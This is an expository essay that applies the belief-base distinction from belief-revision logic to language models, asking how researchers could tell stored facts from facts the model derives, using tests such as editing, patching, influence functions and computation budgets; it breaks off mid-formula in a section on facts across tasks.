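# Which facts does a language model store, and which does it derive when asked?

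## What is a belief base, and why ask whether a language model has one?

A belief base is the set of propositions that an agent holds explicitly, as distinct from those it only derives from them. The term comes from the theory of belief change, the study in logic, philosophy and computer science of how an agent should change its beliefs when it gains or gives up information. Suppose someone believes that a firm's headquarters are in Lyon, and also that they are in France. She may have learned the second fact separately, or she may derive it from the first whenever somebody asks. Her answers would be the same either way, so the difference rarely matters until she learns that she was wrong about Lyon. If she learned separately that the headquarters are in France, she can go on believing it, but if she only derived it from Lyon, she no longer has a reason to.

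The same question arises for large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, but it is harder to answer. A model may give both answers about the firm, but what it has learned is held in billions of numerical weights, which training adjusted to make it better at predicting text. The weights contain no list of sentences to look through, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether the model stores "France" or derives it from "Lyon". This matters to developers because they now try to correct single facts by changing weights. A correction to one fact should carry over to a second if the model derives the second from the first, but there is much less reason to expect this if it memorised the two separately.

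### Belief sets and belief bases

The standard theory of belief change goes by the name AGM, after the initials of its three originators. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, studied how to remove a proposition from a theory by way of the largest parts of the theory that fail to imply it. Beliefs in this framework are sentences of a formal language. For any set of sentences A, the expression Cn(A) stands for its closure, meaning all the sentences that follow logically from A. A belief set K is a set that already contains everything that follows from it:

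K = Cn(K)

This is a strong idealisation, since no person or machine draws every conclusion from what it believes. It is easier to accept on the philosopher Isaac Levi's reading, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006, revised July 2026), that a belief set holds what someone is committed to believing, which is more than she actually believes. The closure also adds sentences that nobody would count as beliefs in their own right. For example, if someone believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, her belief set also contains the sentence that either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it.

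A belief base B is a set of sentences that need not be closed under logical consequence. Its belief set, Cn(B), contains everything that follows from B. The members of Cn(B) that are not in B are, in the encyclopedia's phrase, "merely derived", and they are lost when B no longer implies them. *On the Logic of Theory Base Change* (Fermé, Herzig and Martinez, 2025) calls the sentences in B explicit beliefs and those that only follow from B implicit beliefs.

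The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson did much of the work on bases. His *In defense of base contraction* (1992) argued that bases can account for repeated changes of belief, which the closed approach had not yet handled satisfactorily. A base is also usually finite, which, as *Kernel contraction and base dependence* points out, suits finite machines and arguably makes it a better model of a cognitive agent. A closed set is always infinite, since even one sentence has infinitely many consequences.

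AGM distinguishes three ways to change beliefs. Expansion adds a proposition and removes nothing. Revision adds a proposition and removes whatever conflicts with it. Contraction removes a proposition without adding its negation. Someone who contracts "the headquarters are in Lyon" ends up with no view on whether they are there. Contraction shows the difference between the two kinds of belief most clearly.

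### The Lyon example

Let p be "the firm's headquarters are in Lyon" and q be "the firm's headquarters are in France". One agent has the base {p, q}, perhaps because she read each fact in a different place. Another read only the address and believes that if the headquarters are in Lyon, they are in France, so his base is {p, if p then q}.

The two bases have the same closure. The second implies q, because q follows from p and "if p then q". The first implies "if p then q", because in classical logic a conditional follows from its consequent. So each base implies every member of the other, and the two agents agree on every question their beliefs settle.

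To contract p from each base, we look for the largest subsets of that base that do not imply p. Here "largest" means that adding back any missing member would make the subset imply p.

| Base | Subsets that do not imply p | Largest of these | Does it imply q? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {p, q} | the empty set; {q} | {q} | Yes |
| {p, if p then q} | the empty set; {if p then q} | {if p then q} | No |

The first agent still believes that the firm is in France. The second has lost that belief, though he hasn't come to believe that the firm is somewhere else. He has only a conditional whose antecedent he doesn't believe. Hansson calls such pairs statically equivalent but not dynamically equivalent.

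We can also try the same contraction on the belief set that the two agents share. Counting only sentences built from p and q, that set has two largest subsets that do not imply p. They are the closure of q, which keeps the belief about France, and the closure of "p if and only if q", which drops it. The belief set gives no basis for choosing between them. AGM therefore adds a selection function that picks the best candidates, and the result of the contraction is what those candidates have in common. The two agents then differ in their selection functions. The belief set leaves out how each agent held q, so we have to record that information elsewhere, either in a belief base or in a selection function.

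One variation on the example is a base with redundancy, {p, q, if p then q}. Here the agent has memorised q, that the firm is in France, but could also have derived it from the other two beliefs. Contracting p leaves {q, if p then q}, so the agent still believes q. For the purposes of belief change, a fact the agent could derive doesn't count as derived if the base also contains it.

In the second variation, each agent gives up q instead of p. The agent with {p, q} drops q and keeps p, the Lyon address, since nothing in her base connects the two. The agent with {p, if p then q} has no q to drop. The largest subsets of his base that do not imply q are {p} and {if p then q}, so he has to choose between giving up the conditional and giving up the address. If he has no preference and keeps only what the two subsets share, he loses both. Removing a derived belief requires removing a premise, and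 there may be several candidates.

### From sentences to weights

A stored fact is one that a language model can state without using other facts as premises. A derived fact is one that the model reaches by combining stored facts while it is answering. A model's belief base, if it has one, would consist of its stored facts.

Suppose a developer changes the weights so that the model answers "Milan" where it used to answer "Lyon". If the model stored the country separately, it will presumably still answer "France". If it works out the country from the city, and stores the fact that Milan is in Italy, it should now answer "Italy". Later sections cover how to run such tests properly and what they have found.

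An edit of this kind does more than contract, because it replaces the old fact with a new one. It most resembles revision, which AGM builds from two steps, first contracting the negation of the new proposition and then adding the proposition. An agent who accepts "Milan", and who also holds that Milan is in Italy and that the firm has a single headquarters, cannot consistently keep "France", even if she learned it on its own. The first step of revision would make her drop "France" or give up something else, but a change to a model's weights includes no such check. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists this among twelve open problems with treating edits as belief revision, since there is no obvious reason why a little extra training on one input and output should set off any belief-revising process that the model has learned. So a model that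 memorised "France" separately could easily place the firm's headquarters in Milan and still place the firm in France.

Some of their other problems are more fundamental. A model might have one set of beliefs, as an agent does, or it might express the beliefs of different agents depending on the context, or it might be closer to a database, a passive container for data that people curate. AGM also deals only in full belief, whereas a model assigns probabilities to words. These problems make it hard to say that a model believes things. But the distinction between stored and derived facts seems to require only that some answers depend on other facts in the model while others do not, and we can ask whether that is true even of a database.

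We also should not expect a model's answers to be closed under consequence. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) notes that AGM revision is co-NP-complete in general, which in practice makes exact versions infeasible at large scale, even for software written for the purpose. For a language model, we need to distinguish three collections: the facts it stores, the facts it can state, and everything that follows from what it stores. The second and third are the same for an ideal reasoner. In a language model they may differ widely, since facts learned in training can "be recited but fail composition" (*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, 2026).

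### Facts, hops and bridge entities

Research on this subject mostly represents facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Beyoncé, latest album, *Cowboy Carter*), an example from Hase and colleagues. This format leaves out a lot, including general rules and anything vague, but it makes facts easy to count, test and chain together.

A hop is one step from an entity to another through a relation. "Who is the performer of *Imagine*?" is a one-hop question, and so is "Who is the spouse of John Lennon?" Putting them together gives a two-hop question, which will serve as the standing example from here on: "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" It comes from Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, who give it to models as a sentence to complete. It rests on two triples:

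- (*Imagine*, performer, John Lennon)
- (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono)

*Imagine* is the source entity, Yoko Ono is the target entity, and John Lennon is the bridge entity. Lennon is the object of the first triple and the subject of the second, and his name does not appear in the question. In general, if the triples are (e₁, r₁, e₂) and (e₂, r₂, e₃), a two-hop question specifies e₁, r₁ and r₂, the answer is e₃, and the bridge is e₂.

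The Lyon example has the same structure. The question "In which country does the firm have its headquarters?" can be a two-hop question with Lyon as its bridge, and the triple (Lyon, country, France) serves as "if p then q".

A model may answer a two-hop question correctly without taking both hops. Yoko Ono's name and the song's title often appear together in text, so the model may have learned a direct link from one to the other. Such a link is a shortcut, because it leads to the right answer without going through the bridge entity. In the terms of the previous example, it is a q that the model stores independently.

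### How a model produces an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The splitting differs between models and can look arbitrary; Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, mention that one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then refines that vector step by step. The vector that represents a token at a given layer is a hidden state. (Some authors say "activation", and "residual stream" for the running sequence of hidden states at one token.)

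Each layer has two parts. The attention block lets the hidden state at one token take in information from the hidden states at other tokens. The MLP block, short for multilayer perceptron and also known as the feed-forward block, works on each token's hidden state by itself. Neither block overwrites what came before. As *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) writes it, with x for the hidden state that enters a layer, each block adds its output to a running total:

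x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ is what the next layer receives. A piece of information that an early layer writes can thus stay available to later ones, although a later layer can also write over it in effect, by adding something that cancels it.

Attention gives the model access to the current token and earlier ones, but not to later ones. In the running example, the song title "Imagine" comes after "spouse" and "performer", so the hidden states at the title can include information from both words. The hidden states at "performer" are computed before the title is available, so the model can only use the title to identify John Lennon at the title itself or at later tokens.

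The MLP block deserves a closer look because many methods for editing facts change its weights. It computes

MLP(x) = W_down · f(W_upᵀ x)

where the two W's are tables of weights and f is a simple nonlinear function. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, describe a common interpretation of this formula as a store of keys and values. In one version of it, each column of W_up is a key and the matching column of W_down is a value. The better the incoming hidden state matches a key, the more of that key's value the block adds to the total. In another version the key is the whole pattern f(W_upᵀ x), which W_down turns into a value, so that the number of possible keys has no limit. It is tempting to read the first version as a list of stored facts, one per entry, and so as a belief base after all. Whether facts really line up with entries like that is an empirical question,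 and a key-value reading of the formula doesn't answer it.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last token into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the next token comes from that distribution. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, once each and in a fixed order. The models that Biran and colleagues examined ranged from 32 layers in the smallest to 80 in LLaMA 3 70B.

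To produce a longer text, the model appends the new token to its input and runs again. As Lincroft and colleagues explain, each run depends only on the weights and the text so far. This is why it matters whether a model writes out its reasoning before its answer, which is called a chain of thought. If it first writes "The performer of *Imagine* is John Lennon", the bridge entity becomes part of the text, and only a one-hop question about Lennon's spouse remains. If the model has to answer at once, it can combine the two facts only inside the forward pass that produces the first token of "Yoko Ono", a process called latent reasoning. An answer reached either way is a derived fact, but a model could be good at one kind of reasoning and poor at the other.

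### Looking inside, and changing what is there

One way to study what happens during a forward pass is to read a hidden state. The logit lens, for example, applies the model's final step at an intermediate layer to see which tokens the hidden state there is closest to. This indicates what information is present, but a model may carry information that it never uses, and it may use information that the lens does not detect.

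The other way is to intervene. In patching, a researcher replaces a hidden state with one from another run and checks how the output changes. The example in *PatchLens* takes three forward passes. The first, on "The Eiffel Tower is in", leads to "Paris", and the researcher saves its hidden states. The second, on "The Colosseum is in", leads to "Rome". For the third, the researcher runs the Colosseum sentence again, but replaces the hidden state at one layer and one token with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that hidden state was enough to produce the change in that setting. If the output doesn't change, the relevant information was somewhere else. A proper experiment repeats this across layers, tokens and many pairs of sentences.

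In the *Imagine* example, one could ask the same question about a different song and copy the hidden state at that song's title into the run about *Imagine*. If the model now names the spouse of the other song's performer, the copied state carried the information that picks out the answer. But this one swap doesn't show whether that state represented only the song or already represented the performer.

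A knowledge edit is a targeted change to a model's weights that is meant to replace one fact with another. Benz and colleagues define it over triples, where the new weights should encode the desired triple and leave the rest of the model's knowledge unchanged. In practice, according to Hase and colleagues, an editing method changes the model's output for some prompt from an old answer to a new one. Editing is loosely related to belief change, and *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) groups it with unlearning among the methods for "related changes in parameterized knowledge".

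According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), researchers have traditionally checked three things after an edit. Reliability means that the new answer appears on the original prompt, generalisation means that it also appears on paraphrases, and locality means that answers to unrelated prompts stay the same. (Benz and colleagues instead use "locality" for confining the edit to a small part of the weights, and "specificity" for the requirement that only the targeted fact change.) Some newer tests also cover propagation, which is how an edit changes facts that follow from the edited one.

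Propagation and specificity conflict, and the theory of belief bases helps show where. Specificity requires that "only the targeted fact should change". This requirement makes sense when it applies to the base. An edit should change one stored fact and leave the other stored facts alone, but the facts derived from them may change as a result. Suppose an edit makes Bono the performer of *Imagine*. The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* should then be Bono's wife, Ali Hewson. If the requirement applied to everything the model can state, the spouse would have to remain Yoko Ono, which is absurd. To apply the requirement only to the base, we need to know which facts the model stores.

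## How could one tell a stored fact from a derived one?

### Explicit and implicit belief

Most of us would agree that we believe there are fewer than 9 planets, fewer than 10, fewer than 11, and so on without end, but nobody has room to store each of these beliefs separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses this example to distinguish explicit from implicit belief. Someone explicitly believes a proposition if her mind contains a representation with that content, in the right sort of way. She implicitly believes it if she believes it without such a representation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that implicit belief may require only that she could quickly derive the proposition from something she explicitly believes, such as that there are 8 planets.

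The proposal clearly distinguishes explicit beliefs from the rest, but because swiftness comes in degrees, there is no sharp boundary between what someone implicitly believes and what merely follows from her beliefs. Someone who believes there are eight planets surely also believes there are fewer than 11. It is less clear that she believes the number of planets is the cube of a prime, though that follows too.

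Logicians have drawn the line using logical consequence. In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, Levesque (1984) says that an agent explicitly believes the sentences she actively holds true, and implicitly believes whatever follows from them. In *In Praise of Belief Bases*, Lorini (2018) treats an agent's explicit beliefs as the members of her belief base. Her implicit beliefs are whatever she could deduce from the base together with the common ground, the information that all the agents take for granted. In his example, an agent has p in her base and everyone takes "if p then q" for granted, so she implicitly believes q. Similarly, someone who has read only the firm's Lyon address, and knows as everybody does that Lyon is in France, implicitly believes that the firm is in France.

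In Lorini's logic, explicit beliefs are also implicit beliefs, because every proposition follows from itself. So if we learn that an agent implicitly believes q, we can't infer whether q is in her belief base, the list of sentences she explicitly believes. *Multi-Agent Belief Base Revision* (Lorini and Schwarzentruber, 2021) gives a procedure for checking both kinds of belief. For an explicit belief, it tests whether the sentence is on the agent's list, and for an implicit one, it goes through every state of affairs compatible with the list. A language model has no such list, so we can't test for its explicit beliefs this way.

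### Storage without sentences

One might conclude that a language model has no belief base at all. Philosophers had this argument about much smaller neural networks. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued from what they called propositional modularity. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* explains this as the common-sense view that beliefs are functionally discrete states that we can interpret one by one and that each play a causal role. They concluded, in Stich's later summary, that this view is incompatible with certain connectionist models of memory, in which information resides in the weights between simple units. If the same weights contribute to everything a network has learned, no part of the network is its belief about Lyon in the way that an entry in a belief base would be.

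The usual reply defines storage by what it does. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that a state counts as a belief because of its causes and effects, whatever its internal structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with a hard drive, which could be plastic or steel and use magnetic tape or lasers, as long as it interacts with the computer in the right way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief* also describes beliefs partly by the actions they cause and how they interact with other mental states. On this approach, a model can store a fact however many weights are involved, as long as producing the fact doesn't require other facts as premises.

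This seems right, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. To find out whether "France" relies on "Lyon", we have to change "Lyon" and leave most other things alone. If every change that removed "Lyon" also disturbed hundreds of unrelated facts, it would be hard to tell what "France" had relied on. So we need to be able to change facts more or less separately, even if they don't have separate locations in the weights.

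A system can also answer a question without having stored the fact or derived it. The encyclopedia describes a chess computer whose many programmed strategies almost always lead it to bring its queen out early. No line of the program states this as a rule, and the rule can't be quickly derived from any of the lines. Similarly, a language model could answer "France" for any firm with a French-sounding name.

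Stored and derived facts are harder to tell apart if a model stores facts the way a map does. Moving a mountain north on a map immediately changes its distance from the coast and its direction from the oasis, whereas changing a sentence about the mountain changes no other sentence until somebody draws the inferences. Some philosophers think that human beliefs are more like maps. If a model stored places this way, changing Lyon to Milan would also change the country from France to Italy, even if the model had never combined two facts to get from the city to the country.

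### Four tests

The table gives the result we would expect from each of four tests if the model had only one way of arriving at "France".

| Test | If the model stores "France" | If the model derives "France" from "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance: what did the training data state? | Some text places the firm in France | Texts give the firm's city, and the country of that city, but never the firm's country |
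| Dependence: what happens if we change Lyon to Milan? | The answer is still "France" | The answer becomes "Italy" |
| Intermediate step: do hidden states represent Lyon, and does replacing it matter? | Replacing Lyon makes no difference | The answer follows the replacement |
| Budget: how much computation does the answer need? | One forward pass is enough | The model may need to write out steps |

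Each test can mislead in its own way, so agreement among several is much stronger evidence than a clear result from one.

### Provenance

Stored facts are easiest to tell from derived ones when researchers write the training data themselves. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The researchers chose the attributes at random so that no fact followed from any other. A model that reliably gives the right birthplace must therefore have stored it.

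They also wanted to distinguish storing a fact from memorizing a sentence. For each person, they held back some of the sentence templates and tested the model on those, so it had to produce the fact in wording that its training data never used for that person. Their baseline was an ideal model that predicted from how common each attribute value was, with no information about individuals. Any model with a lower prediction error had to contain information about particular people.

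Ordinary training text doesn't allow such control. As *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) points out, models learn facts and how to manipulate them at the same time. There is also too much text for anyone to search for every way a fact might be worded.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, approached the problem by estimating which documents had affected a model's answers. The direct way to measure this would be to remove a document, train the model again and compare the results, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. An influence function approximates the effect using the model that already exists:

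influence of x on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L(x, θ) is the training loss on document x, and f is a score based on the log-probability of the answer. H is the Hessian, which describes how the loss curves around the current weights. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the direction in which training on the document moves the weights, corrects it for that curvature, and gives the effect the resulting shift would have on the score. A high value means that counting the document more heavily in training would have made the answer more likely.

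They applied this to two Command R models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million training documents for each question. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or a linear equation, and the models wrote out their working.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the 35-billion-parameter model, the figures were 30% and zero, though its factual questions were more obscure, such as the year in which the Beinecke Library opened. Ruis and colleagues also searched a random subset of all the documents they had ranked, and found answers to reasoning steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500. The mathematical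 figures were therefore low not simply because the data lacked the answers.

Text that showed how to do the calculation did rank highly. Code or mathematics for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger. Documents that strongly influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to other slope questions with different numbers. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation.

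This is decent evidence that the models recalled facts and worked out sums. It is weaker evidence that they derive one fact from others, because sums require a procedure, while the *Imagine* question requires two particular facts. A model would seem to have derived that answer if the influential documents covered who performed the song and whom John Lennon married, but none connected the song to Yoko Ono. Ruis and colleagues did not run this kind of test.

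The method has limits. The 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data, and the estimate covered only the weights of the MLP blocks. The factual questions were also chosen so that each model got half of them wrong, so 55% is not a rate for facts that the model knew. Contrary to expectation, influence in the larger model was slightly more concentrated on the top documents for mathematics than for facts. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, but they allow that the result could be noise.

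Even a perfect record of the training data would not show in some cases whether a model stored a fact or derived it. A model can fail to retain a fact that its training text states, then derive it from other facts it did retain. A search that finds no statement of the fact may also have missed one. Ruis and colleagues often found answers to their English questions in documents in other languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese. A model can also learn the shortcut from *Imagine* to Yoko Ono from text that never states how they are connected.

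### Dependence

The test of dependence involves changing a premise and checking what happens to the conclusion, which makes it the closest test to the theory of belief change. For example, if a model is edited to treat Bono as the performer of *Imagine* and is then asked for the performer's spouse, it should name Ali Hewson if it derives the answer, but still name Yoko Ono if it relies on a memorised link from the song.

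The new answer has to follow from the new premise, because a clumsy edit can also change neighbouring answers by accident. Repeating the edit with several performers helps show whether the spouse given in the answer changes to match each time. If it does, a memorised link to Yoko Ono can't be producing the answers, although something map-like still could.

An unchanged answer is more ambiguous. The model may lack the information about whom Bono married. The edit may have changed the reply to one prompt without changing whatever the model uses to answer the longer question. Or, like the agent with the redundant base {p, q, if p then q}, the model may have memorised the conclusion and also be able to derive it. In that case the test will correctly show that the fact is stored, but it won't show that the model can also derive it. A researcher would need to remove the memorised answer to see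 that.

It is also sometimes unclear what should change. Hase and colleagues ask where the British prime minister would live if not at 10 Downing Street, which has several about equally plausible answers. Many other connections are probabilistic. Learning that an animal is a vertebrate should change our estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but it is hard to say by how much.

To solve this, they built a setting in which they could calculate the right response to an edit. They generated a corpus of noisy sentences from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and trained a transformer on it. They then fitted a Bayesian model to the same data, which gave the exact probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign after each edit. The transformer's probabilities consistently differed from these, so the edits had failed to carry over to related facts as they should have. But we can't tell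 from this alone whether the transformer had stored those facts separately or derives them from something the edits were too superficial to change.

### The intermediate step

If a model derives the answer "Yoko Ono" when asked for the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*, its hidden states should represent John Lennon before it answers. A researcher can test this by looking for that representation, then replacing it with one of another performer to see whether the answer changes to that performer's spouse.

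Both parts are necessary. Even if a model has memorised a direct link from the song to Yoko Ono, the title may well call up Lennon too, so finding a representation of him doesn't show that the model uses it to get the answer. If no such representation is found, the method of reading may have missed it.

Replacement deals with the first difficulty, but a state copied from a question about a U2 song might represent Bono or only the song. A stricter test copies a state from a sentence that mentions Bono and no song, and inserts it at a layer where the model should already have identified the performer. If the model had identified only the song by then, a representation of Bono would be of little use, since the model would still need to look up a performer and Bono has none. If the answer reliably becomes Ali Hewson, that suggests the model goes from performer to spouse at that point. Experiments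 that replace the bridge entity have found this kind of effect in some models and for some questions.

A positive result applies only to the prompt and model the researchers tested. The same model might derive the answer when asked about "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*" and use a shortcut when asked "Who was married to the singer of *Imagine*?"

### Budget

The fourth test varies how much computation the model can do before it answers. We might ask for the country of the firm's headquarters and require the answer as the next word, then ask again and let the model write any amount of text first. If it answers correctly only the second time, and writes "The headquarters are in Lyon" before answering, it has probably derived the country from the city.

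In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open-weight models, from families including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They used 24 benchmarks, sorted in advance into those that mostly require recalling facts and those that mostly require working something out. The instruction raised the average reasoning score in 14 of the 16 models and the average knowledge score in 9, but only the rise in reasoning scores was statistically significant. The comparison is loose because the conditions differed only in the instruction, and a model may write out steps without being told to.

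Written reasoning helps more when there is something to derive, but an improvement from it doesn't reliably show that a fact was derived. Writing can also help a model recall a fact it has stored. And some models can combine two facts in a single forward pass, so a model that answers without written reasoning may still have derived the answer.

Multiple-choice questions complicate this further. Wang and colleagues tested six of the models on questions, some of which had the correct option removed so that "none of the above" became the right answer. On SciQ, a set of school science questions, this change sharply reduced accuracy across the models, and step-by-step reasoning only partly made up for the drop. The models had evidently been relying on the right answer being among the options. A budget test with answer options may therefore measure how well a model recognises a fact rather than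 whether it can produce one.

### Consequence under a budget

The closure Cn(B), which contains everything that follows from a base B, takes no account of budgets. A proposition that takes a thousand steps to derive belongs to it just as much as one that takes a single step. For a language model it is more useful to define

D_c(B) = the propositions that the model reaches from B under computation budget c

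where c could be one forward pass, or a written chain of thought of up to, say, a thousand tokens. Logicians have long had reasons to want something like this. *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, a Stanford thesis from 1984, models belief in terms of deduction and relates the result to the more usual models based on possible worlds. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* sets out logics for people or machines with limited reasoning abilities, whose beliefs need not include every logical truth. In those systems the logician lays down what an agent can infer. With a language model, we have to find out D_c(B) by testing.

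D_c(B) is probably incomplete, meaning that it omits some things that follow from what the model stores. The model may store that Lennon performed *Imagine* and that he married Yoko Ono, but fail to combine the two facts in one forward pass. D_c(B) may also be unsound, meaning that it contains things that don't follow. When asked who the performer of *Imagine* married, the same model might answer "Paul McCartney", a name that often appears near Lennon's.

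Applying D_c twice can also add conclusions, whereas Cn(Cn(B)) = Cn(B). D_c(D_c(B)) can be larger than D_c(B) because a conclusion that the model has already reached can serve as a premise for the next step, as Lennon's name does in a chain of thought. A bigger budget can also lose answers that a smaller one produced. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, one model, Gemma-7B, scored lower on both knowledge and reasoning when told to reason step by step, so it must have lost some answers that it gave correctly without the instruction.

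A proposition is derived at budget c if it is in D_c(B) but not in B. If a model can name Lennon's wife from the song title only after writing Lennon's name, her name is derived at the budget of a chain of thought but cannot be derived at the budget of one forward pass. Dennett's "swiftly derivable" left this limit vague. Fixing c makes it definite, although the choice of c is still open.

The amount of computation a model is allowed matters when testing an edit. Suppose an edit makes Bono the performer of *Imagine*. Asked for the performer's spouse, the model could answer "Ali Hewson" when it writes out its reasoning and "Yoko Ono" when it must answer immediately. It would have derived the new answer while still storing an old link. Reporting only that the edit had or had not propagated would be misleading without specifying how much computation the model was allowed.

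### Signals from whole benchmarks

Wang and colleagues looked for general signs of derivation in the network's activity that could replace these tests. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they measured how widely attention was spread over the input and what share of the values in each hidden state were close to zero, at each layer and for all 24 benchmarks.

The benchmarks appeared to differ in how much of the hidden state was near zero in the lowest layers. But this pattern depended on how the questions happened to end. When the researchers added the same short ending to every question, the order of the benchmarks changed, with a rank correlation of only 0.37 between old and new. They found no significant difference between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, with or without the added ending.

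A second measure held up better. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the correct option from the model's hidden state before the model answered. On two knowledge benchmarks, BioMixQA and SciQ, the classifier became more accurate from the middle layers onward in three different models. In Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, it barely beat always guessing the most common option on two reasoning benchmarks, LogiQA and MathQA. The difference remained when the researchers swapped the prompt templates between the two groups of benchmarks. This fits the idea that a model often has a recalled answer ready before it starts to write, but has to work towards a derived one.

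Even so, the overlap is considerable. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the classifier beat the guessing strategy by 0.18 on LogiQA, a reasoning benchmark, and by 0.22 on BioMixQA, a knowledge benchmark. Wrong options in reasoning questions also tend to resemble the right one more closely, which could explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues did no patching, and they claim only associations, not causes.

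Better measurements of the same kind still couldn't show whether a model stores or derives a particular fact, because the researchers labelled each benchmark by what its questions seemed to require, before looking at how any model answered them. A mathematics problem that a model had memorised would count as reasoning. So would "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", whether the model first identifies Lennon as the performer or has learned to follow the song's title with "Yoko Ono".

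## Is a single remembered fact one entry in the model?

If a language model has a belief base, a memorised fact should behave like one item on a list. Every question about the fact should lead to the same item, and removing that item should remove the fact from every answer. Researchers now have a fairly good idea of how a model recalls a fact, and the process only partly matches this description.

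### How a model recalls a fact

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined which text activates the keys in MLP blocks. They used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They sampled 160 keys and collected the passages that activated each one most strongly. Human annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers they were more often topics, such as television shows.

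The MLP block does have entries, but they don't match facts one to one. A key that responds to television shows in general is much broader than a fact about one show. The blocks also blend many values at once. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the word ranked highest in the block's output was not ranked highest in any single value.

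Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the recall of single facts through two models that are now old, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. One was "Beats Music is owned by", which leads to "Apple". They found three steps:

1. Early MLP blocks add information about the subject to the hidden state at its last token, here the end of "Beats Music".
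2. The last token of the prompt takes in the relation, "is owned by".
3. In the upper layers, attention at the last token picks out the attribute that the relation asks for and copies it from the subject.

For the first step, they read the subject's hidden state with the logit lens. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off the early MLP blocks at that token reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

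Researchers stopped the last token from attending to other tokens for a few layers at a time to find out when information reached it. Blocking the relation words cut the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject cut it by up to 60%, with the largest effect in later layers. In GPT-2, an attention layer ranked the final answer above every other token for 68% of the prompts. That answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention was selecting it from many candidates.

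On this account, when a model completes "The performer of *Imagine* is", the hidden state at the title collects a lot of information about the song. Attention then selects John Lennon because the prompt specifies the performer. The same process could also add Yoko Ono's name at the title, which would give the model a shortcut from the song to her.

The fact that Lennon performed *Imagine* would then depend on MLP blocks in several layers and on attention. When attention extracted the answer, the weights of at least one attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) encoded the link between the subject and the answer in 30% of cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J.

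Some of this machinery is shared by many facts. Zucchet and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies. The models went through a long plateau during which they could recall almost nothing about any individual, although the attention patterns for recall were already forming. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. This could mean that a model has a shared procedure for looking up facts and a separate record for each one. Each record would be spread over many weights but could still work as a single entry.

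### One fact, several tasks

If a model used the same record to answer every question about a fact, then learning the fact for one kind of question should let it answer other kinds too. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested this on OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published checkpoints, copies saved at many points during training. They chose 230 facts on topics such as capital cities and company headquarters, and asked for each fact in six ways, which they call tasks. The model had to continue a plain sentence, fill in a blank, answer an open question, choose the right option, choose the wrong option, or judge whether a statement was true.

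A model that can't yet handle multiple-choice questions will fail them whatever it has stored, so the prediction has to allow for this. For a fact f and a task t, let E(f, t) be the first checkpoint at which the model reliably gives f on t. Let E(f, other) be the first at which it gives f on any other task, and E(t) the first at which it gives at least a quarter of all the facts on t. A single record for each fact implies that

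E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other), E(t))

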